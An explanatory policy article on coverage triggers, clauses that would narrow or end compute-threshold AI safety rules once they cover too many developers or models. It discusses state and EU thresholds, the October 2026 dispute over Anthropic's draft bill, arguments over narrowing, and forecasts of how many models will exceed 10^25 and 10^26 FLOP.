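# Compute rules that narrow or expire when they cover too many AI developers or models

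## What a coverage trigger is and why compute rules come to cover more models

A coverage trigger is a clause that automatically ends or narrows a law's obligations once the law covers more than a set number of AI models or developers. It is meant for laws that identify the most powerful models by how much computation went into training them. Legislators usually write a fixed compute threshold into these laws, but developers train larger models every year, so a rule written for a handful of companies comes to apply to many more.

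Training an AI model means adjusting its numerical parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the training data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 FLOP is ten times as much, or one order of magnitude more. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

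The simplest law based on training compute sets a fixed threshold above which obligations apply. Illinois sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A developer whose model exceeds it must report a critical safety incident, such as unauthorized access to the model's parameters, within 72 hours of learning facts that make it reasonable to believe one occurred. According to a summary on the legal-news site Mondaq, the limit drops to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

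Compute is attractive mostly for practical reasons. It tracks a model's performance reasonably well, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Large runs are also expensive, so universities and small firms stay below the threshold, at least at first. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also describes training compute as an imprecise guide to harm, and concludes that a threshold should select models for closer scrutiny and that there should be a way to update it.

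There is also no agreed way to measure training compute, so two laws with the same threshold can cover different models. Most published estimates include only the final pre-training run, the long phase in which a model learns from broad data. The EU AI Act also includes the compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

### The thresholds in force

The US government was the first to use a compute threshold. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, set the threshold for certain obligations at 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

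The European Union's threshold is lower. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which gives its provider duties beyond those that apply to all general-purpose models. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

Three American states have since adopted a compute threshold of 10^26. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Its heaviest duties, which begin on January 1, 2028, are to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent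 audit.

California and Illinois use a compute threshold and then a revenue threshold. Any developer above 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and has some duties. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

The common number is probably deliberate. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three statutes as apparently coordinated on purpose, and KPMG (2026) suggests that converging state rules could become a de facto national standard. Each law covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, so if a coverage trigger ended one state's obligations, a developer serving the whole country would still have much the same duties in the other two.

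### Why a fixed threshold covers more models every year

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. To see how such growth affects a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, suppose the leading developer has just passed it and each developer after that has a largest run half the size of the one ranked just above. Everyone's runs then grow fourfold a year.

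| Years later | Largest run (FLOP) | Largest run as a multiple of the threshold | Developers above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 16 | 5 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 64 | 7 |

If runs grow fivefold a year, the counts over three years are the same, though an eighth developer ends just short of the line. A developer whose runs use a tenth of the leader's compute crosses the line about 20 months after the leader if runs grow fourfold a year, and about 17 months after if they grow fivefold.

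The number of models above a fixed line grows faster than the number of developers, because a model above the line stays above it. If each developer above the line trains two such models a year, the running total in the example goes 2, 8, 18, 32. The even spacing is invented, and real developers might cross the line almost together. Actual forecasts are steeper than the example. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect the handful of models above 10^26 FLOP to grow to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

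The growth rate is the least certain input, because chips are scarce, costs are rising, and running very many processors in parallel is hard. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, and called that claim dubious because other estimates put the run nearer to 10^26. If the largest runs grow more slowly than assumed, the middle column of the table will be wrong. The last column would be less affected, because a dollar buys more computation each year, so other developers keep reaching a fixed threshold even when the largest runs have stopped growing.

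### Four ways to limit a rule's reach

A legislature that sees this coming has several options, and people often run them together.

The bluntest option is an expiry date, which ends the obligations on a day chosen in advance. In the example, the law would cover seven developers when a three-year expiry ended it. The expiry would still end the law if growth had stalled and only one developer were covered.

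When a rule requires a review, an official must reconsider the number and may change it. In the advanced AI framework it published in June, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, asks for a review of the coverage criteria at least once a year. The outcome depends on who conducts the review, and the number may well stay the same.

A frontier-relative threshold is set at some fraction of the largest training run to date, rather than at a fixed number. If the fraction is one tenth, the threshold in the example rises from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP over the three years, and the rule covers four developers throughout. The number of developers stays the same because they are evenly spaced in the example. If followers closed the gap to the leader, a frontier-relative rule would come to cover many developers too.

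A coverage trigger leaves the threshold alone and depends on the coverage count, the number of models or developers above it. When the count passes a stated coverage limit, the obligations either lapse, which ends them for everyone, or narrow, so that they continue for fewer developers or models or with fewer duties. With a limit of five developers, the trigger in the example would take effect midway through the third year, when the sixth developer crosses the line. A specimen might read:

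> If, as of June 30 of any year, more than 20 developers have each trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, the obligations in this Act lapse on the following January 1. The lapse takes effect without a finding or decision by any official.

The 20 and the dates are placeholders. The second sentence makes the clause self-executing, unlike a review, which changes nothing until an official acts. But for the clause to work, somebody still has to know that a twenty-first developer exists.

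There is little evidence that any legislature has adopted or considered a coverage trigger. The closest federal bill is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It sets a compute threshold of 10^26, and its definitions and rules on updating thresholds contain no coverage trigger. An official may raise the thresholds after a review held every two years. Anthropic's framework includes no trigger in its scope provisions. Mondaq's account of the Illinois law's scope and duties doesn't mention one either, though a summary could easily omit it. These are only a few texts, and another bill may contain one. For now, the coverage trigger is best treated as a drafting idea with no known working example in AI law.

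### The October 2026 dispute over 10^25

The complaint that a coverage trigger is meant to address became a public quarrel in October 2026. On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly pitching a draft federal AI safety bill to lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

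David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, responded on X with a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), which reproduced the post, described the draft as treating models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems.

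Sacks is right about the direction if we consider only the compute threshold, because a fixed number does nothing to stop coverage from growing. In the example above, a 10^25 threshold already covers four developers on the day the leader passes 10^26, and it covers ten three years later.

Anthropic's framework, however, combines the compute line with a test of company size. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. A startup that trains a 10^25 model on a research budget of $300 million, with $100 million in AI revenue, falls outside. The size test becomes more useful as compute gets cheaper, because more small firms can then afford a 10^25 run on research budgets far below $1 billion.

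For some companies, the framework is narrower than state law. Under the Illinois act, a small lab that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP has transparency and incident-reporting duties whatever its revenue. The framework would impose none on it unless it passed one of the two money tests. However, the framework would cover a large company whose biggest model falls between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which the state laws do not.

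*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) made an earlier version of this proposal. It argued that criteria based on a model's training compute may quickly go out of date, that giving a regulator the power to update them may prove difficult, and that the law should target large developers as companies. Bills have been moving that way. The FRONTIER Act reserves many of its duties for developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The Great American AI Act, the broader draft it came from, set a revenue threshold even for ordinary "frontier developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

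The size test addresses Sacks's warning only if Anthropic's draft bill includes it. Otherwise, the warning stands more or less as he wrote it. The law firm Baker Botts summarized the draft in November, and its *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the size test to the June framework, not to the draft. The spokesperson's statement suggests that the draft keeps the test, but it describes the bill generally and does not mention the test.

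Anthropic's fuller defence does not settle the point. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language and had been shared with a small number of congressional offices. He responded to what he saw as the four main criticisms, which concerned the override of state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm at which the bill applies, and whether Anthropic had updated its proposal after the summer's security incidents. The compute line was not among them, and most critics thought the bill was too weak.

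One of those criticisms still bears on Sacks's point. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill's rulemaking powers "almost nonexistent" compared with those in the FRONTIER Act, in remarks collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. If his judgment also applies to the coverage criteria, the draft dropped the June framework's annual review, and only Congress could change the 10^25 threshold.

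Even a bill that kept the size test would cover every company that passed both tests, with no limit on their number. The framework adjusts the $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, but AI revenues can grow much faster than prices, so the list of covered companies could keep growing. It is unlikely to include "most of Silicon Valley," though, because the rule is limited to firms with $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget.

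## Deciding whether a growing number of covered models justifies narrowing the rule

Sacks complained that the Anthropic draft would come to cover too many companies. A coverage trigger addresses that complaint by narrowing or ending a rule's obligations once the rule covers too many developers or models. Whether a high count justifies this depends on what each obligation was meant to achieve.

### The argument for narrowing

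The argument has four premises:

1. Legislators wrote the rule for the few most capable models.
2. The agency that enforces it has a limited staff, so every additional model takes attention away from those few.
3. Compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms, and the developers who cross a fixed threshold late are mostly smaller.
4. Once many developers have a dangerous capability, regulating one more of them does little to reduce the danger.

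The conclusion is that the obligations should end or narrow when the coverage count passes some limit.

The wording of the EU AI Act supports the premise about what legislators intended. The Act imposes its systemic-risk duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, read this as a group that changes over time. If the drafters had meant the most advanced models on a particular date, they would have named the date. On that reading, the 10^25 threshold should rise as the most advanced models improve. Biden's executive order set a higher threshold of 10^26, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite an estimate of two such models by April 2025,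 and their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81.

Kumar and Manning also warn that governments which underestimate growth in the number of covered models may fail to build the capacity to enforce their own rules. But an agency that is short of staff can set priorities without any change in the law. For example, it can require the same report from 80 developers and read only five of the reports closely. A staff shortage is a stronger reason to narrow the rule when the agency must act on every model, for instance by approving it or inspecting the developer's security.

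Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, assuming an optimistic price for renting chips and excluding staff and experiments. They cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, the same run will cost under $9 million a little over six years later. If compliance cost $2 million per model (an invented figure), it would rise from 3 percent of the computing bill to 23 percent, and the firms paying it would be smaller.

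That is a good reason to exempt small firms but a poor reason to let the whole rule lapse, which would also release the largest developers from their duties. A size test like the one in Anthropic's framework exempts small firms directly, although it needs careful drafting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds based on company size can cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Anthropic's version counts only AI revenue and AI research spending, which should exclude most of those firms.

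When many developers have models with a dangerous capability, regulating one of them barely reduces the risk, but regulating all of them can reduce it greatly. Suppose that twenty developers have models that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, that each independently has a 10 percent chance per year of letting its model fall into the wrong hands, and that one leak is enough for a disaster. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 88 percent. Perfect regulation of only one developer lowers it to 86 percent, while perfect regulation of all twenty lowers it to zero. If the rule lapses, all twenty become unregulated at once.

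The premise is much stronger if the law can't reach some holders of the capability, such as people who have downloaded the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A single open-weight release can make rules on everyone else nearly pointless for that hazard, even if the law covers only two developers. A drafter who relies on this premise should therefore check directly whether the capability is freely available, because the number of covered developers or models is a poor indicator of that.

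### The argument against narrowing

The argument against narrowing the rule is that if the danger depends on what a model can do, a model that was dangerous when three developers could build it is still dangerous when thirty can, and there are now more such models. Heim and Koessler make this point about cheaper chips, which bring more developers over a threshold without making the models above it safer. They write that regulators who raise the threshold to spare those developers "accept a higher level of risk for society".

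Algorithmic progress strengthens the objection, because better model designs and training methods let developers build a more capable model with the same amount of compute each year. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, estimates that reaching a given capability takes about one-sixth as much training compute as it did the year before. To keep covering that capability, a legislature would have to cut a 10^26 threshold to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A coverage trigger would instead narrow the rule as the number of covered models grows.

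Individual models show the same trend. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in training and scores 126 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, used about a fifth as much compute and scores 146. Of the two, only GPT-4 exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although DeepSeek-V3.2 is the stronger model.

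This comparison is a reason not to narrow the rule, because a model that only just crosses the threshold today may be far more capable than one that crossed it three years ago. But it also weakens the claim that a fixed threshold protects against a fixed hazard, since some capable models already fall below it. Keeping the obligations for the thirtieth developer above 10^26 FLOP does nothing about a developer who reaches the same capability with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

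Risk also does not rise in proportion to the number of models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* criticizes training compute as a measure of risk partly because it doesn't account for how companies distribute models or how people adopt them. Thirty models with few users could do less harm than three widely used ones. Society may also get better at protecting itself. If hospitals patch their systems faster, for example, a model with a given hacking ability can do less damage. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as the upper limit on how fast a threshold might have to fall, and say the right rate depends on defences and on how many people are trying to cause harm. They also acknowledge that algorithmic progress gives a reason against lowering the threshold, because better algorithms let startups and academics train models that were once out of their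 reach, and a lower threshold would burden more of them.

### Who reaches a new capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer an argument that might seem to settle the matter in favour of rules for the frontier alone. They describe a model's performance, *p*, as the result of two conversions:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. The cost of reaching a given level of performance therefore falls over time, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more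 than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance a developer gets for a given amount of spending also rises, which they call the performance effect.

The same improvements that let a small developer match last year's best model also let the biggest spender build a better one, so the biggest spender keeps finding new capabilities first.

Together, Epoch's sixfold annual improvement in algorithms and the 2.1-year doubling for chips make a given capability about 8.3 times cheaper each year. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reach today, and three developers have constant budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million. The largest has the capability now, the middle one gets it in about 13 months, and the smallest gets it in a little over three years. By then, the largest developer can buy what would cost about $1 trillion today.

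The real gap could be wider, because the largest developers have raised their budgets quickly and keep many of their algorithmic advances secret. It could also be narrower. On some tasks, improving a model beyond a certain level makes it no more useful, so followers catch up as the leader nears that level. Followers can also avoid the cost of training if a leading developer publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them. Pilz and colleagues present their curves as conceptual, so the curves support a claim about the order in which developers arrive, but the length of the delay has to be measured.

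There is a good case for confining the rule to the frontier if its purpose is to find out what new models can do. If the developers with the most compute encounter new dangers first, testing their models warns everyone else, and the government usually learns nothing new from running the same test on a thirtieth model. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the biggest spenders on compute helps with the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

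Pilz and colleagues predict that dangerous capabilities will spread to people with fewer resources and, in some cases, worse intentions, so their argument gives no reason to think that later arrivals are safe. It does suggest that there will be time to prepare between the first discovery of a capability and its spread. They propose that the leading developers use this time to share what they learn with governments, which could then screen orders for synthetic DNA, control laboratory equipment, or contract with those developers to build defences with their stronger models. These measures will not work against some hazards. A very good protein model, for example, may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one. Pilz and colleagues say that governments may have to limit who can obtain capabilities that strongly favour the attacker, which is the opposite of letting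 rules on later entrants expire.

Leading developers will also miss some dangers. Developers may not discover everything a model can do before they release it, and some hazards come from specialized models trained with little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that biological design tools broadly like it could play a crucial role in developing bioweapons. The thresholds under discussion are all far higher than that, regardless of how many models they cover.

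### How long the lead lasts

Open-weight models give the best evidence on how long the interval is, because they show when a capability leaves its developer's control. They used to lag far behind closed models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks.

The lag has been much shorter since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. For the first months of 2026, Epoch measured a lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, which is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

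Hacking is the dangerous capability on which evaluators have most directly compared open-weight and closed models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had lagged behind closed models by six to ten months.

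The cost of copying an attack had fallen too. AISI estimated that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

These figures call for some caution because they measure months between release dates, and models released a few months apart can differ greatly in ability if the frontier has just jumped. AISI saw such a jump in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and said its result did not predict when open-weight models would repeat it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable at it than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company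 Moonshot AI, and The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag for hacking at six to seven months.

Frontier models therefore provide roughly half a year's warning of hacking ability, and perhaps less of general ability. These measurements include no comparable series for biology, and AISI says that nobody should infer one from its hacking results. Half a year is enough time to patch software, but probably not to pass a law or even to complete one cycle of the specimen clause in the previous section, which counts developers in June and changes their obligations in January.

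Attackers can do serious damage with a model weaker than the best available. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

A rule that covers only frontier models will miss open-weight models that are nearly as capable. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risk but reportedly does not cover open-weight ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A fixed compute threshold may miss them too. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the European and American thresholds. Yet it scores 148 on Epoch AI's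 index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August 2025.

### What a first filter can decide

Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds should serve only as an initial filter, and that a closer look at each model should determine which precautions the developer must take. In their view, the filter should let regulators see what is being built and make companies invest in understanding the risks of their models.

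Heim and Koessler argue that compute is only loosely connected to harm. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these links is imperfect. They conclude that a compute threshold should trigger duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as notifying the government or testing the model, while expensive and lasting duties should depend on a measure more closely tied to risk, such as the test results. They allow some precautions, including security for the model's parameters, to start at the threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

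If that is right, raising a threshold is a normal correction when tests have shown that the models just above it are harmless. Transformer's 2024 opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* described testing the next generation of models and raising the threshold if nothing dangerous turned up. A coverage trigger narrows the rule without this testing, even though the arrival of a twenty-first developer is not evidence about the first twenty.

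Heim and Koessler include heavy burdens and costly oversight among the reasons to raise a threshold, so they would consider the number of developers relevant. But their framework limits what that number can justify. If tests show that a model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the duty to restrict that help is based on the test results and should remain even if the compute threshold changes.

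The EU AI Act already exempts a model above 10^25 FLOP from the additional duties if its provider can demonstrate that it poses no systemic risk, regardless of how many models are covered. This process is slower than a coverage trigger and requires the European Commission to judge the evidence. But unlike a clause based on a count, it can exempt harmless models while keeping dangerous ones covered.

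Transformer's piece explicitly set aside the harder question of whether thresholds should rise in the long run to keep pace with the frontier or fall as dangerous capabilities reach smaller models. A drafter has to answer it, but the answer can differ between the law's duties because they serve different purposes.

### A test for each duty

For each duty in the bill, legislators can ask what would be lost by exempting a developer whose new model can do nothing that an existing model can't.

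If exempting a model would withhold only information that the government already has, the duty serves to give early warning of new capabilities, and it can be narrowed to the most advanced models as the frontier moves. But if the exemption would leave another dangerous model unprotected, the duty guards against a fixed hazard and should not lapse just because the number of covered models has grown.

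| Duty | What an exemption would lose | Can it follow the frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for capabilities that no earlier model had | Very little, if the leaders have searched properly | Yes |
| Giving the government advance notice of a training run | Little, if the run is well below the largest | Yes, though keeping it costs almost nothing |
| Testing for a known dangerous capability | Knowledge of whether this model has it | No |
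| Securing the model's parameters against theft | Protection for one more copy of the capability | No |
| Blocking known kinds of misuse | A barrier to people using this model | No |
| Reporting serious incidents | A lesson for others, and a prompt response to this incident | No |

The two rows about testing are the most likely to be confused, because bills tend to call both "model evaluation". An open-ended search for unknown abilities is expensive and requires skilled people. Checking for an ability already found in other developers' models can be a standard test, which a small firm could run from published instructions. A bill that separates the two can require only the standard test of later entrants, which spares them most of the cost and still identifies who holds a dangerous model.

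Incident reporting is harder to classify than the table suggests. The first report of a new kind of failure gives early warning. Later reports of the same failure may add nothing new, but an agency still has to respond to them if people are in danger. Developers also have nothing to file until something goes wrong. An increase in the number of companies with models capable of causing an incident therefore seems a poor reason to drop Illinois's 72-hour rule.

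Duties tied to the largest training run should also cover models trained with much less compute, since the largest run does not always produce the most capable model. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, put training compute at 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scores slightly higher. A rule that covered only models within a factor of five of the largest run would have required a search for new capabilities in Grok 4 but not in GPT-5.

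Fixed-hazard duties also need to end eventually, or the law will keep guarding against things that no longer matter. They should end based on evidence about the hazard. Tests might show that the feared capability gives attackers no real help, or defenders might have fixed the vulnerabilities it exploited. An equally capable open-weight model might also already be in circulation, in which case protecting a closed model from theft achieves little. US export rules once used this reasoning to exempt some closed models. Even then, the developer's other duties may be worth keeping, because a popular chatbot that refuses to help with an attack still stops people who would never have bothered to download a model and run it themselves.

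## Choosing what to count and where to set the limit

A limit of 20 can end a rule in its third year or its tenth, depending on whether it counts models or developers. In the earlier example of evenly spaced developers, the running total of models above 10^26 FLOP passes 20 during the third year. Only seven developers are above that threshold at the end of that year, and the twenty-first does not cross it until the tenth.

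The drafter should choose what to count based on why the rule has a limit. If the worry is that a small agency will have too many files to read, the drafter should count the files it receives. If the argument is that a capability has spread too far for regulation to help, the drafter has to count everyone who has it, in any country.

### Models or developers

A count of models rises whenever a company that is already covered trains another. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, from about mid-2025, contains 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them.

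The developers that would gain most from a lapse can also raise a model count most easily. If the count were two models short of the limit, a large developer could train two more, at a computing cost of about $70 million each by Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate.

Inflating a count of developers requires adding a developer, but a company can do that on paper. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) defines a developer as the entity that undertakes the creation of a model, and notes that one developer can span several legal entities. If the clause counted legal entities, a company could raise the count by putting each training run in its own subsidiary, so the drafter should treat companies under common control as one developer. A merger of two developers would then lower the count by one, even if both companies' models stayed on the market.

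Counting developers also avoids some hard questions about what a model is. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how a law should treat a model that keeps learning after its release. A count of models might include it only once, however much training its developer added. But a count of developers poorly measures an agency's workload, since 12 developers might release 15 or 60 models in a year.

### Ever trained, new this year, or still in use

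A running total of all models ever trained can only go up, so a clause that uses one works almost like an expiry date that nobody knows in advance. The total also includes models that nobody uses any more.

A yearly count can fall again after a slow year. Developers can influence it by moving a December release to January or by bunching several releases into one year. Averaging the count over two years would make such timing less effective.

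If the concern is misuse, the best count is of models still in service, because outsiders can't misuse a closed model that its developer has withdrawn, unless someone stole the parameters first. But developers decide when to withdraw a model, so a developer that wanted the rule to lapse could keep an obsolete model in the count by offering it to a single customer. Open-weight models effectively never leave service, because people keep their copies.

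A count of developers needs a time window too. The reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have required a company that stopped meeting the criteria to keep reporting until it had filed seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. If a trigger counted the companies that file reports, it would include a company for almost two years after it left the business. The proposal also covered companies that planned a 10^26 run within six months, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). Plans are a poor basis for a count because a company can announce a run and then cancel it.

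### Fine-tuned versions

Whether a rule counts fine-tuned versions or only base models could change the total more than any other choice. Epoch AI leaves fine-tuned versions out of its list. If it included them, a single open-weight model above the compute threshold could add hundreds of entries, because every fine-tuned version of it would also have total training compute above the threshold. If a rule counted these versions and expired when the total got too high, a few dozen hobbyists could unintentionally end the obligations of every large developer.

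A rule that counts models therefore needs a minimum amount of new training above which an adjusted model counts as a new one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites guidelines for the EU AI Act under which a modified model is distinct if the modification used more than one-third of the original training compute. For a base model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that means more than 10^26 FLOP of further training.

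A developer can limit how many of its models count under this rule by improving one model in steps that each stay below the one-third threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that industry observers put post-training, the work done after a model's main training run, at 10 to 20 percent of total training compute. Upgrades of that size would not count, even though OpenAI's o1 got much of its advantage in mathematics and coding from new post-training methods. The drafter could prevent this by adding up the compute used for all modifications since the last version that counted.

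Developers can also keep a model below the limit by choosing how to count its compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out repeated computation and discarded branches of a training run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* argues that such exclusions would let developers omit substantial parts of their work.

### Worldwide or within the jurisdiction

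Five of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list are headquartered outside the United States: Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Mistral and Z.ai. An American rule with a limit of ten developers would already have ended if it counted developers worldwide, but not if it counted only American companies.

Counting by where a model is available is usually better than counting by where its developer is headquartered, since a French company selling to Americans gives an American agency as much work as a Californian one. Officials can also obtain this count. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, so a European trigger could count those notifications. Developers could lower the count by keeping a model off the European market, but they would lose customers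 there.

Much of the information for a worldwide count has to come from companies with no duty to report to the regulator. A foreign developer could raise the count by issuing a press release about a huge training run, and American officials might have no way to check the claim. This is a problem for the argument about diffusion, which depends on the worldwide count. A drafter who relies on that argument would do better to test whether the capability is available, as the previous section suggested, than to count models abroad.

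### How Kumar and Manning forecast the count

The drafter then needs some idea of how fast the count will grow. Kumar and Manning published a forecast in April 2025, using Epoch AI's database of notable models. The database includes models that are, for example, widely cited, expensive to train or heavily used. Their method has five steps.

1. They project the compute that the world will use for all AI work. The database shows growth of 6.3 times a year, and a separate forecast by Romeo Dean gives 3.4 times. They give Dean's figure three times the weight, which comes to about 4.1 times a year, and add random variation.
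2. They assume that 40 percent of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. They draw at random the share of training compute that the year's largest run takes up, from a range of 5 to 50 percent.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023.
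5. They fill each size class with randomly drawn models until its compute runs out, and count the models above each threshold. They repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

The pattern in the fourth step is a simple formula. If *m* is a model's training compute as a fraction of the year's largest run, then the share of all training compute that goes to models of that size or smaller is

*A*(*m*) = *m*^*k*

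where *k* has been between about 0.9 and 1.1. If *k* is 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest run share 10 percent of the compute, and the models above them share 90 percent.

The third step strongly affects the result. In one of their examples, if the largest run takes 5 percent of the year's training compute, there is room for about 56 models within a factor of ten of it, compared with about five if the largest run takes half. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how concentrated the industry is, which is hard to predict.

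These are the running totals at the end of each year, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method by running it for 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the models in the database. For 2023, the simulation gave a median of 22 models above 10^24 FLOP, with an interval of 13 to 44, and the actual number was 19. Above 10^25, both the median and the actual number were four. The actual number fell inside the interval for all three thresholds they tested in each of the four years.

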